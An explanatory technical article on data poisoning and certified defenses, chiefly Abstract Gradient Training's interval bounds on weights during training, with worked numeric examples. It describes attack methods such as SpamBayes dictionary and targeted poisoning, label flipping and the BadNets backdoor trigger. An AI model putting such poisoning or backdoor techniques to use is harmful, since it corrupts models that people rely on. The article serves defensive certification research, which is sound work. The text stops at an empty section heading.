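# Bound propagation and partition aggregation as certified defenses against data poisoning

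## What is data poisoning, and what does a certificate against it promise?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone changes, adds or removes training examples so that the machine-learning model trained on them misbehaves. Anyone who trains on outside data, such as user reports, crowdsourced labels or web pages, runs this risk. A poisoning certificate is a mathematical proof that no such attack up to a stated size can change a given result, such as the class the model assigns to one image.

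Some early data poisoning attacks targeted spam filters. SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, learns from emails labelled as spam or legitimate. It scores each word by its association with spam and combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it with emails containing all 98,568 words of an English word list. Because these emails really were spam, the victim would train the filter on them as spam. This raised the spam scores of ordinary words, so the filter began to reject legitimate mail. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on. Those emails made up 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained seven times as many words as all the original mail.

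### What attackers want, and what they can change

The dictionary attack is untargeted. It degrades the filter's performance on legitimate mail in general until the victim stops using it. A targeted attack aims at particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. Nelson and colleagues also built a targeted attack, in which a contractor wants the filter to block a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam full of words that the bid probably contains, such as the rival's name and products. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

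In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker places there. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a traffic-sign detector to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a small yellow square on it. The detector misclassified more than 90% of the marked stop signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a backdoor attacker needs control over the test input as well as the training data. NIST also observes that routine accuracy monitoring usually detects untargeted attacks. Such monitoring mostly misses backdoors and targeted attacks, because they leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

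Attackers also differ in which parts of the data they control. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. Spammers try this on Gmail by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. A clean-label attacker supplies examples but doesn't control their labels, as when someone uploads files to a malware-scanning service that takes its labels from antivirus software.

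A proof needs exact limits on these powers. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) defines a bounded attacker who may alter up to $n$ examples, changing the features of each by at most $\epsilon$ and the label by at most $\nu$, with both distances measured in a chosen norm. For an image, $\epsilon$ could be the largest permitted change to any one pixel. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ and letting labels switch class gives label flipping. The paper also defines an unbounded attacker who may add or remove up to $n$ examples, where the added examples can have any content. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) also covers replacement, in which the attacker swaps up to $n$ examples for arbitrary new ones. Methods differ in how they count changes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), for example, counts an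 altered example as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. Work on certificates usually assumes the attacker knows everything, including the architecture, the data and the starting weights. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, justify this assumption on security grounds, since a defense shouldn't rely on secrecy and a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details.

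### Why testing a defense does not settle the matter

Nelson and colleagues tested a defense against their own attacks. For each incoming email, the defense trains small filters with and without that email, and discards it if including it harms the filters too much. In preliminary experiments, the defense caught every dictionary-attack email and raised no false alarms on ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack, which damages the filter's handling of one future message, so measurements on existing mail may not reveal the harm.

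If they had tested only the dictionary attack, the defense would have looked complete. Steinhardt and colleagues argue more generally that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense that stops known attacks may still fail against a new one. NIST cites later work in which two methods for filtering out poisoned examples failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Sosnin and colleagues describe the result as an arms race in which even the latest defenses come with no guarantee.

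A certificate covers every attack inside its threat model, including those that nobody has invented yet, but guarantees nothing about attacks outside it. For example, a certificate against limited changes to the training data does not cover tampering with the training code.

### Training by gradient descent

Most methods in this field concern neural networks, and the proofs depend on how these networks learn. A model is a function $f(x, \theta)$ that maps an input $x$ to an output using adjustable numbers $\theta$, called weights. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output for a training example is from the example's label. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would grow if that weight increased, so moving the weights slightly against the gradient lowers the loss.

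Stochastic gradient descent repeats this step many times. At each step it takes a small group of examples, the batch $B$, averages their gradients, and updates the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f(x,\theta), y)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training usually takes several.

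A poisoned example contributes its own gradient to its batch. It also shifts the weights at which training computes every later gradient, so clean examples in later batches push the model differently. The formula doesn't cap the size of a single gradient, and Steinhardt and colleagues note that even one poisoned point can in some cases change a model arbitrarily.

Let $M(D)$ be the weights produced by training on dataset $D$. $M$ is a function of the data only if the starting weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate are fixed. Otherwise two runs could differ by chance alone, and we couldn't attribute the difference to the attacker.

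### The formal promise

Let $T(D)$ be the set of all datasets that the attacker could produce from $D$ within the threat model and budget. A certificate for a property $P$ is a proof of the statement

$$\text{for every } D' \in T(D),\ \text{the model with weights } M(D') \text{ has property } P.$$

For a classifier, $P$ is usually the property that the model gives a particular input $x$ the same class as the model trained on $D$ does. One can also look for the largest budget at which the statement still holds. This budget is a lower bound on the number of examples an attacker must change to alter the prediction. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) pursues similar guarantees for the output of language models.

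One way to prove the statement is to train on every dataset in $T(D)$ and compare the results. In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) calculate that this means training 92 models for 13 training examples of which up to two may be missing, and about $10^{23}$ models for 1,000 examples with up to ten missing. Their tool, Antidote, instead analyzes whole sets of datasets at once. For one image of a handwritten seven, it proved in 90 seconds that the classification holds with up to 192 poisoned examples. Training on every possible dataset would have taken about $10^{432}$ runs.

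A method is sound if it never certifies a result that an allowed attack could change, and complete if it certifies every result that is in fact safe. Antidote and Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), the method of Sosnin and colleagues, are both sound but incomplete. Each works with a set of outcomes that contains everything the attacker could cause, plus some outcomes that no attacker could. If the property being certified holds throughout this larger set, it holds for every allowed attack. If it fails somewhere, it may fail only for outcomes that no attacker could cause, so an uncertified prediction may still be safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) achieves both soundness and completeness for standard training by writing training as an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such problems take a lot of computation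 to solve, and most work on neural networks aims only for soundness.

### Certified, correct, and correct on average

A certificate guarantees that poisoning within the budget cannot change the prediction for $x$. The prediction may still be wrong even without poisoning, because the definition does not depend on the true label of $x$. For example, a useless spam filter that ignores its training data and lets every message through would be certified for every prediction at any budget.

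Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the method also certifies the prediction at a given budget. Clean accuracy is the share classified correctly with no attack assumed. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and a method certifies 70 of those 90 predictions and four of the wrong ones at a budget of ten examples. Clean accuracy is 90% and certified accuracy is 70%, because the four wrong predictions don't count even though they are certified.

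Certified accuracy is pessimistic in one respect. As Levine and Feizi point out, it is calculated as if the attacker could use the full budget on a different set of poisoned examples for each test input. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset, which usually can't cause errors on all the vulnerable inputs. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any single attack within the budget.

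The phrase "certified defense" earlier had a different meaning. Steinhardt and colleagues used it for a bound on the average loss over future test inputs, for a defender who first discards outliers and then trains a simple classifier on the remaining data. Their bound is approximate and assumes that average loss on the clean training data is close to average loss on new data, and that discarding outliers does little damage to the clean part of the training set. For an idealized defender who knows the true centre of each class, the certified upper bound on test error in telling handwritten ones from sevens was 7%, even after an attacker added poisoned points amounting to 30% of the clean data. A more realistic defender has to estimate the centres from data that include the poison, and an attack of the same size drove that defender's error to 40%. Film reviews were far easier to attack, and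 adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the idealized filter.

An average error rate doesn't show which inputs fail. The contractor's rival cares about one email, which a classifier with a 7% error rate could still misclassify. The methods of Levine and Feizi and of Drews and colleagues give guarantees for individual predictions without assuming that test inputs resemble the training data, but each input needs its own proof.

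### Certifying data that may already be poisoned

Steinhardt and colleagues start their analysis from a clean dataset. In practice, a developer has only the dataset they received, which an attacker may already have poisoned. Proving that such a dataset would withstand further poisoning seems to offer little reassurance.

A certificate computed from the observed dataset also covers the unknown clean dataset if the allowed changes are symmetric, meaning that any changes the attacker can make within the budget can also be undone within the budget. Call the clean dataset $D^*$ and the observed one $D$. If the attacker turned $D^*$ into $D$ with at most $n$ changes, then at most $n$ changes turn $D$ back into $D^*$, so $D^*$ belongs to $T(D)$, the set of datasets reachable from $D$ within the budget. The certificate holds for every dataset in $T(D)$, so the model's prediction on $x$ is the one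 that clean data would have produced. The developer can know this without finding any poisoned examples.

Replacements and bounded changes to features and labels are symmetric in this sense, but pure insertion is not, because undoing it requires deletion. Drews and colleagues handle insertion by choosing $T(D)$ to fit the suspected attack. For example, if an attacker may have contributed ten points, they certify against the removal of any ten.

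The argument depends on the budget, which no one can determine from the data. If an attacker made 50 changes and the certificate covers only 10, the clean dataset may lie outside $T(D)$, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also doesn't cover every other poisoned dataset the attacker could have produced from the clean data. Two datasets that are each $n$ changes from $D^*$ can be $2n$ changes from each other, so covering all the alternatives would take a certificate with twice the budget.

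Bound propagation, the approach behind AGT, takes a training procedure as given and computes how far an attacker could change its outcome. Partition aggregation and randomized smoothing over training sets instead train an ensemble of models on separate parts or random versions of the data, and derive the certificate from the models' votes.

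## How can interval bounds follow a model through its training?

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) keeps a lower and an upper bound for each of the model's weights, which together form a box. It updates the bounds at every training step so that the box always contains the weights that training would have reached on any dataset the attacker could create. Any property that holds for all weights in the final box therefore holds for every model the attacker could have produced.

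Sosnin and colleagues built AGT on interval bound propagation, which was developed to defend a finished model against attackers who alter its input. In that setting the weights are fixed and only the input varies. AGT has to handle varying weights too, and to bound gradients as well as outputs.

### Trading datasets for weights

Let $\theta^L$ and $\theta^U$ be the lists of lower and upper bounds. The parameter interval $[\theta^L, \theta^U]$ is valid if

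$$\theta^L \le M(D') \le \theta^U \quad \text{for every } D' \in T(D),$$

where the inequalities apply to each weight separately. Let $J(\theta)$ be any measure of the attacker's success against a model with weights $\theta$, such as the model's average loss on a test set. For every valid interval, Sosnin and colleagues prove that

$$\max_{D' \in T(D)} J(M(D')) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in [\theta^L, \theta^U]} J(\theta).$$

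To prove the inequality, let $\theta^\circ$ be the weights produced by training on the allowed dataset where the attacker does best. Since the interval is valid, it contains $\theta^\circ$. The maximum on the right runs over the whole interval, so it is at least $J(\theta^\circ)$, which is the left-hand side.

Computing the left-hand side requires searching through datasets and training a model on each one. For the right-hand side, we need only an upper bound on a function over a box, which existing verification tools can compute. The resulting bound is looser because the box usually contains weights that no allowed dataset would produce.

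To certify one prediction, let $J$ be 1 if the model changes its answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the right-hand side is 0, no allowed attack can change the answer. To bound an average over many test inputs, Sosnin and colleagues bound the worst case for each input separately and average the results. This is sound but pessimistic, because the weights that are worst for one input may not be worst for another.

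AGT keeps the starting weights, the example order and the training settings fixed, as the definition of $M$ requires. A defender can drop the assumption of a fixed order by taking the worst case over the whole dataset at each step instead of over one batch. Sosnin and colleagues warn that relaxing these assumptions takes more computation and weakens the guarantees.

### Arithmetic with intervals

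AGT computes a valid interval by carrying out every operation of training on intervals instead of single numbers. Three rules cover most of the work:

$$[a,b] + [c,d] = [a+c,\; b+d]$$

$$[a,b] - [c,d] = [a-d,\; b-c]$$

$$[a,b] \times [c,d] = [\min(ac,ad,bc,bd),\; \max(ac,ad,bc,bd)]$$

For example, $[1,2] + [-3,1] = [-2,3]$. Subtraction pairs opposite ends, because a difference is smallest when the first number is low and the second is high, so $[1,2] - [-3,1] = [0,5]$. Multiplication requires checking all four products of the ends, since multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. For $[1,2] \times [-3,1]$, the products are $-3$, $1$, $-6$ and $2$, so the result is $[-6,2]$.

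Matrix multiplication consists of multiplications and additions, so the same rules extend to it. It becomes simpler when one of the matrices is fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, give the standard formula for a layer $y = Wx + b$ with known weights and an input between $x^L$ and $x^U$. Split $W$ into its positive entries $W^+$ and its negative entries $W^-$. Then

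$$y^L = W^+ x^L + W^- x^U + b, \qquad y^U = W^+ x^U + W^- x^L + b.$$

Multiplying by a positive weight turns the input's lower bound into the output's lower bound, while a negative weight turns it into the upper bound. For a function that never decreases, the output bounds are the function's values at the input bounds. This covers the ReLU, the usual activation function in these networks, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

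Each rule returns an interval that contains every possible result, so a long chain of operations stays sound. However, the intervals can be wider than necessary. If $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, then $x - x$ is always zero, but the subtraction rule gives $[-1,1]$ because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as separate quantities.

### Bounding the gradient of one example

A feed-forward network with $K$ layers computes

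$$\hat z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \sigma(\hat z^{(k)}),$$

starting from the input $z^{(0)} = x$. Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, and the last $\hat z^{(K)}$ is the output $\hat y$. During training, AGT passes each example through this calculation with intervals for all weights and biases. If the attacker may change the example's features by up to $\epsilon$, the input becomes the interval $[x-\epsilon, x+\epsilon]$ as well. This box matches the threat model exactly when the budget limits the largest change to any one feature. For other norms Sosnin and colleagues use the same box, which is sound but includes changes that the attacker can't make.

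A small example network has one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no biases. Its first weight $w$ lies in $[-0.1, 0.3]$ and its second weight $v$ in $[0.5, 1]$. The training example is $x = 2$ with label $y = 1$, and nobody has tampered with it. The hidden neuron receives $wx$, which lies in $[-0.2, 0.6]$, and the ReLU turns this into $[0, 0.6]$. Multiplying by $v$ gives an output in $[0, 0.6]$.

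The next step bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. For the squared loss $(\hat y - y)^2$, this gradient is $2(\hat y - y)$, which lies in $[-2, -0.8]$ in the example. If the attacker could also move the label by up to $\nu$, $y$ would be an interval too, and the gradient's interval would be wider by $2\nu$ at each end.

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which compares the true label with a probability $p_i$ for each class:

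$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \exp(\hat y_j - \hat y_i)}.$$

The lower bound on $p_i$ combines the lowest output for class $i$ with the highest outputs for the other classes, and the upper bound does the reverse. The gradient for class $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the attacker may flip the label to any class, $y_i$ could be 0 or 1, so the gradient lies in $[p_i^L - 1,\; p_i^U]$. One possible flip therefore adds 1 to the width of the interval for every class. For a small network on toy data, Sosnin and colleagues found that allowing five flipped labels widened the bounds about as much as allowing small feature changes to 200 examples. In regression, where labels are numbers, a change to the label does less harm than an equally large change to the features, because the feature interval affects both the forward and the backward pass,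 while the label interval enters only in the backward pass.

Backpropagation then works from the output towards the input, and AGT again replaces each operation with its interval version. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $\hat z^{(k)}$. In ordinary form the steps are

$$\text{gradient for } W^{(k)} = g_k\, z^{(k-1)\top}, \qquad g_{k-1} = \sigma'(\hat z^{(k-1)}) \circ \left( W^{(k)\top} g_k \right),$$

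where $\top$ swaps rows and columns and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The gradient for the biases $b^{(k)}$ is simply $g_k$. The slope $\sigma'$ of a ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If a neuron's input interval contains zero, the attacker may be able to switch the neuron on or off, and the slope becomes the interval $[0,1]$.

In the small network, the gradient for $v$ is the output gradient times the hidden value, $[-2,-0.8] \times [0,0.6] = [-1.2, 0]$. For $w$, the output gradient first passes back through $v$, giving $[0.5,1] \times [-2,-0.8] = [-2,-0.4]$. The hidden neuron's input interval contains zero, so its slope lies in $[0,1]$, and multiplying by this interval gives $[-2,0]$. Multiplying by the input $x = 2$ then gives the gradient for $w$, $[-4,0]$.

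The interval for $v$ is wider than necessary. Its lower end, $-1.2$, combines an output of 0 with a hidden value of 0.6, but a hidden value of 0.6 produces an output of at least 0.3. The lowest gradient $v$ can have is $-0.84$.

### Combining the gradients in a batch

Stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients in a batch, and the attacker can tamper with only some of the examples. AGT therefore keeps two pairs of bounds on the gradient of each example $i$. The bounds $\delta_i^L$ and $\delta_i^U$ apply if example $i$ is not tampered with in this batch. They still account for poison in earlier batches, because they hold for every set of weights in the current parameter interval. The wider bounds $\tilde\delta_i^L$ and $\tilde\delta_i^U$ also allow for tampering with example $i$ itself. Averaging the wider bounds over the whole batch would be sound but loose, because it would treat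 every example as poisoned. Sosnin and colleagues derive a tighter rule for each threat model. Only the upper bounds appear below, since the lower bounds follow by symmetry.

If the attacker can change up to $n$ examples by limited amounts, the average gradient is at most

$$\Delta^U = \frac{1}{|B|} \left( \sum_{i \in B} \delta_i^U + \text{the sum of the } n \text{ largest values of } \tilde\delta_i^U - \delta_i^U \right).$$

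Tampering with example $i$ can add at most the difference $\tilde\delta_i^U - \delta_i^U$ to its bound, so tampering with any $n$ examples can add in total at most the sum of the $n$ largest differences.

If the attacker can remove up to $n$ examples, the average rises most when the smallest gradients disappear:

$$\Delta^U = \frac{1}{|B| - n} \left( \text{the sum of the } |B| - n \text{ largest values of } \delta_i^U \right).$$

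Removing an example leaves the others in their batches, so the average covers fewer examples. The bound also covers an attacker who removes fewer than $n$ examples, since dropping more of the smallest values can only raise the average of the rest.

If the attacker can replace examples with arbitrary new ones, no bound exists for ordinary training, because a single example can have a gradient of any size. Sosnin and colleagues therefore change the training procedure. They clip each entry of each example's gradient to the range $[-\kappa, \kappa]$, so that anything above $\kappa$ becomes $\kappa$ and anything below $-\kappa$ becomes $-\kappa$. An inserted example then adds at most $\kappa$ to the sum for any weight, and $n$ of them add at most $n\kappa$:

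$$\Delta^U = \frac{1}{|B|} \left( \text{the sum of the } |B| - n \text{ largest values of } \delta_i^U + n\kappa \right).$$

In this formula, the bounds $\delta_i^U$ apply to clipped gradients. The rule replaces each of the $n$ smallest with the largest possible gradient.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a batch has four examples whose gradients for one weight, without tampering, lie in $[2,3]$, $[0,1]$, $[-1,0]$ and $[-3,-2]$. The attacker may tamper with one example. A limited change to an example would extend its interval at each end by 0.5, 2, 1 or 0.25, respectively. The clipping level is $\kappa = 4$.

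| What the attacker may do in this batch | Lower bound on the average | Upper bound on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change one example by a limited amount | −1 | 1 |
| Remove one example | −1.33 | 1.33 |
| Replace one example with anything | −2 | 2 |

Treating all four examples as open to limited changes would have given an upper bound of about 1.44 instead of 1. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, Sosnin and colleagues found that substitution gave the loosest bounds and removal gave the tightest, since removal depends only on gradients of examples that are actually in the data. How removal compares with limited changes depends on how large those changes are allowed to be.

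Training methods that protect the privacy of individual examples already commonly use clipping. They usually shrink the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit, but AGT clips each entry separately. Wicker, Sosnin, Shilov and colleagues (2024) chose per-entry clipping in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, an earlier application of AGT to added and removed examples, because it suits bound propagation better. Per-entry clipping is a non-decreasing function, so it can be applied directly to the two ends of an interval, whereas rescaling a gradient by its length makes every entry depend on all the others.

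A lower $\kappa$ limits the attacker more. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker observed tighter bounds with smaller clipping values when they trained classifiers on the outputs of language models. But clipping also applies to clean examples, so a very low value discards much of their contribution. The certificate covers only models trained with the same clipping. For limited changes and removals, AGT can analyze ordinary training without clipping.

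All three rules apply to each weight separately, which makes the bounds somewhat looser. They may allow for an attacker who removes one example to raise the first weight and a different example to raise the second, although a real attacker has to choose one set of examples for all the weights. The rules also allow $n$ changes in every batch, which is more than $n$ changes in the whole dataset. This affects how AGT's budgets compare with those of other methods.

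### Moving the interval

Once AGT has bounds $\Delta^L$ and $\Delta^U$ on the average gradient for each weight, it updates the parameter interval:

$$\theta^L \leftarrow \theta^L - \alpha \Delta^U, \qquad \theta^U \leftarrow \theta^U - \alpha \Delta^L.$$

The bounds cross over because training subtracts the gradient. The lowest possible new weight combines the lowest old weight with the largest gradient.

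Sosnin and colleagues prove by induction that the interval stays valid through the last step of training. Before training, both bounds equal the starting weights, which are the same for every dataset. If the interval is valid before a given step, a run on any allowed dataset has weights $\theta$ between $\theta^L$ and $\theta^U$, and its average gradient $\Delta$ lies between $\Delta^L$ and $\Delta^U$. Its next weights, $\theta - \alpha\Delta$, therefore lie between $\theta^L - \alpha\Delta^U$ and $\theta^U - \alpha\Delta^L$, which are the new bounds. The same argument extends to optimizers that use momentum or adapt the learning rate, such as Adam, if AGT also bounds the extra quantities they keep.

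A model with one weight can illustrate the whole procedure. Let the model be $f(x,\theta) = \theta x$ with squared loss, and let the training set be four copies of the example $x = 1$, $y = 1$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.25 and uses all four examples at each step. The attacker may change one label by up to 0.5, so that label can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

At the first step, each clean example has the gradient $2(\theta - 1) = -2$. The example with the altered label has a gradient between $2(0 - 1.5) = -3$ and $2(0 - 0.5) = -1$, so tampering can add or subtract at most 1. The bounds on the average are

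$$\Delta^L = \frac{-8 - 1}{4} = -2.25, \qquad \Delta^U = \frac{-8 + 1}{4} = -1.75.$$

The new lower bound on the weight is $0 - 0.25 \times (-1.75) = 0.4375$, and the upper bound is $0 - 0.25 \times (-2.25) = 0.5625$. Training on clean data would have given a weight of 0.5. Both bounds are exact because the attacker can reach them by changing the label to 0.5 or 1.5.

At the second step, the weight is uncertain before any new tampering. The gradient of a clean example now lies between $2(0.4375 - 1) = -1.125$ and $2(0.5625 - 1) = -0.875$. For the altered example it lies between $2(0.4375 - 1.5) = -2.125$ and $2(0.5625 - 0.5) = 0.125$. Tampering again adds or subtracts at most 1, which gives

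$$\Delta^L = \frac{4 \times (-1.125) - 1}{4} = -1.375, \qquad \Delta^U = \frac{4 \times (-0.875) + 1}{4} = -0.625.$$

The lower bound moves to $0.4375 + 0.25 \times 0.625 = 0.59375$ and the upper bound to $0.5625 + 0.25 \times 1.375 = 0.90625$. The clean weight is 0.75.

| | Clean weight | Parameter interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | [0, 0] | 0 |
| After step one | 0.5 | [0.4375, 0.5625] | 0.125 |
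| After step two | 0.75 | [0.59375, 0.90625] | 0.3125 |

This time the attacker can't reach the ends of the computed interval, since changing the label moves the final weight only within $[0.65625, 0.84375]$. The computed interval is wider because the update treats the old weight and its gradient as if they could vary independently.

### From the final interval to a certificate

To certify a prediction, AGT passes the test input through the network once more, with every weight replaced by its final interval. A classifier has one output for each class and chooses the class with the highest. The calculation gives bounds on each of these outputs, and the prediction of class $c$ is certified if

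$$\hat y_c^L > \hat y_j^U \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

Suppose a digit classifier's output for "seven" lies in $[2.1, 3.4]$, its output for "one" lies in $[-0.5, 1.8]$ and all its other outputs are below 1. The prediction "seven" is certified because its lower bound, 2.1, is above every other output's upper bound. If the upper bound for "one" were 2.3, the prediction would fail this test, even though there may be no single set of weights that gives "seven" its lowest score and "one" its highest. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) applies the same test when comparing AGT with an exact method, which certifies more predictions.

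Even when the test fails, the bounds can still rule out some mistakes. The model cannot predict any class whose upper bound lies below another class's lower bound. Sosnin and colleagues use this to certify that the prediction stays within a safe set of classes. For a self-driving car, mistaking a lane marking for a person may be acceptable when the opposite mistake is not. If the attacker can also alter the test input, as in a backdoor attack, the input must be represented as an interval too.

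The one-weight model can serve as a classifier that answers "yes" when its output exceeds 1. For the test input $x = 2$, the interval after two steps gives an output between 1.1875 and 1.8125, so AGT certifies that the answer stays "yes". For $x = 1.6$, AGT can't certify the answer because the output interval, $[0.95, 1.45]$, includes values below 1. The prediction is still safe, since the weights that the attacker can actually produce give outputs between 1.05 and 1.35.

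### Tighter forward bounds with CROWN

Plain interval propagation records only a range for each neuron. It does not track how neurons in the same layer depend on the same input, so it may combine a high value of one with a low value of another even if no input produces both. CROWN, a method for verifying networks with fixed weights, keeps more of this information by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. For instance, if a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $-1$ and $3$, its output lies between the lines $0$ and $0.75(z + 1)$.

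CROWN then works backward from an output of the network to the input, replacing each neuron with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. The result is a linear function of the network's input that bounds the output from above, and its maximum over the allowed inputs is easy to find.

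In AGT the weights are intervals, so the coefficients become intervals too. If an interval is entirely positive or entirely negative, CROWN can choose a line as before. If it contains zero, the sign is unknown and neither line is guaranteed to give a valid bound. Sosnin and colleagues then use fixed numerical bounds for that neuron, as plain interval propagation does, and lose the information the line would have provided.

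This version of CROWN isn't always tighter than plain interval propagation, because the order in which one multiplies interval matrices affects the result. Suppose an uncertain input $x$ in $[0,1]$ feeds two neurons, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. Plain propagation works forwards and computes $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$. CROWN works backwards, so it first combines the coefficients, $1 - 1 = 0$, and finds the exact answer, zero. Now suppose the input is known to be 1, but a later layer multiplies the difference by an uncertain weight $v$ in $[0,1]$. Plain propagation first computes $1 - 1 = 0$, and multiplying by $v$ leaves zero. CROWN multiplies both branches by $v$ before subtracting, and gets $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1,1]$. This second problem doesn't arise when all weights are fixed.

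Sosnin and colleagues compared CROWN with plain propagation on networks of different sizes that predict household electricity use. CROWN gave narrower parameter intervals for deeper networks, but plain propagation sometimes did better for shallow, wide ones. In their other experiments they therefore ran both and kept the tighter bound for each quantity, which is sound because both bounds are. They used CROWN only for the forward pass because linear bounds fit the gradient of the loss badly. For the function that turns outputs into probabilities, linear bounds can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1.

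### What the calculation costs

With plain interval propagation, a training step in AGT takes roughly four times as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass, because an interval matrix operation takes at most about four times as long as an ordinary one. Choosing the $n$ worst examples for each weight takes time proportional to the batch size, and a GPU can do this for many weights at once.

CROWN scales less well with network size. For a network with $m$ layers of $w$ neurons each and a batch of $|B|$ examples, ordinary training and plain interval propagation both take time proportional to $|B|\,m\,w^2$. CROWN takes time proportional to $|B|\,m^2 w^3$, because it works back through the network separately for every layer and every neuron. Doubling the width therefore multiplies CROWN's running time by eight rather than four.

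Sosnin and colleagues report that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as standard training. Their timings, on a server with two Nvidia L40 graphics processors, vary more than one would expect from that summary.

| Task | Standard training, seconds per step | AGT, seconds per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
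| Retinal scans | 0.10 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| Steering angles for a car | 42 | 53 | 1.3 |

The low ratios probably occur because some of the work, such as loading the data, takes the same time with or without intervals. On the retinal scans, an ordinary step takes only a tenth of a second, and AGT takes nearly ten times as long.

These times are for one threat model and one budget. A parameter interval computed for $n = 10$ is also valid for any smaller budget, but it is looser than necessary there and doesn't cover $n = 11$. Finding the largest budget at which a prediction is safe therefore takes several runs, or one run that tracks several intervals at once. In an experiment on privacy, Sosnin and colleagues computed a separate set of bounds for every $n$ from 1 to 15. Each interval can be used for any number of test inputs, and each new prediction needs only one more pass through the network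 with interval weights.

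## Why do the bounds on training widen, and how much can tighter methods recover?

After two steps of the one-weight example, AGT's interval was 0.3125 wide, but the weights an attacker could actually produce spanned only 0.1875, from 0.65625 to 0.84375. If training continues, the true range settles at a fixed width, while AGT's interval grows without limit.

### How the two widths grow

Let $s$ be the attacker's change to the one label, anywhere from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The average gradient over the four examples is $2(\theta - 1) - s/2$, so with a learning rate of 0.25 each step is

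$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - 0.25\left(2(\theta - 1) - \frac{s}{2}\right) = 0.5\,\theta + 0.5 + \frac{s}{8}.$$

The attacker gets the largest weight with $s = 0.5$ and the smallest with $s = -0.5$. Subtracting one run from the other gives the width $w$ of the true range:

$$w \leftarrow 0.5\,w + 0.125.$$

Each step halves the existing gap and adds 0.125, so the width approaches 0.25, the value that this rule leaves unchanged.

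Interval arithmetic uses the update in its original form, with $\theta$ in two places. If $\theta$ lies in an interval of width $w$, the average gradient lies in an interval of width $2w + 0.5$. The learning rate scales this to $0.5w + 0.125$. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so

$$w \leftarrow w + (0.5\,w + 0.125) = 1.5\,w + 0.125.$$

Starting from zero, the true width after $t$ steps is $0.25(1 - 0.5^t)$ and the interval's width is $0.25(1.5^t - 1)$.

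| Steps | Clean weight | True width | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.219 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.234 | 1.016 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.250 | 14.2 |

In real training, a weight that is too high gets a higher gradient, which pulls it back down. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $\theta$ in the update rule as unrelated. For the upper bound, it combines the highest old weight with the lowest gradient, although the lowest gradient occurs only at the lowest weight. The pull towards the optimum therefore widens the range instead of narrowing it.

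As a result, AGT can fail to certify answers that no allowed attack could change. Suppose the classifier answers "yes" when its output exceeds 1, and the test input is $x = 2$. After one training step, an attacker can change the answer. AGT certifies the answer after two and three steps. After four, its lower bound on the output is 0.86, so it can no longer certify the answer, although no allowed attack could push the output below 1.64.

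Simplifying the update by hand to $0.5\,\theta + 0.5 + s/8$ would fix this example, because $\theta$ then appears only once. In a neural network, each gradient is a nonlinear function of many weights, and this kind of simplification is generally not possible.

### Why intervals diverge near the optimum

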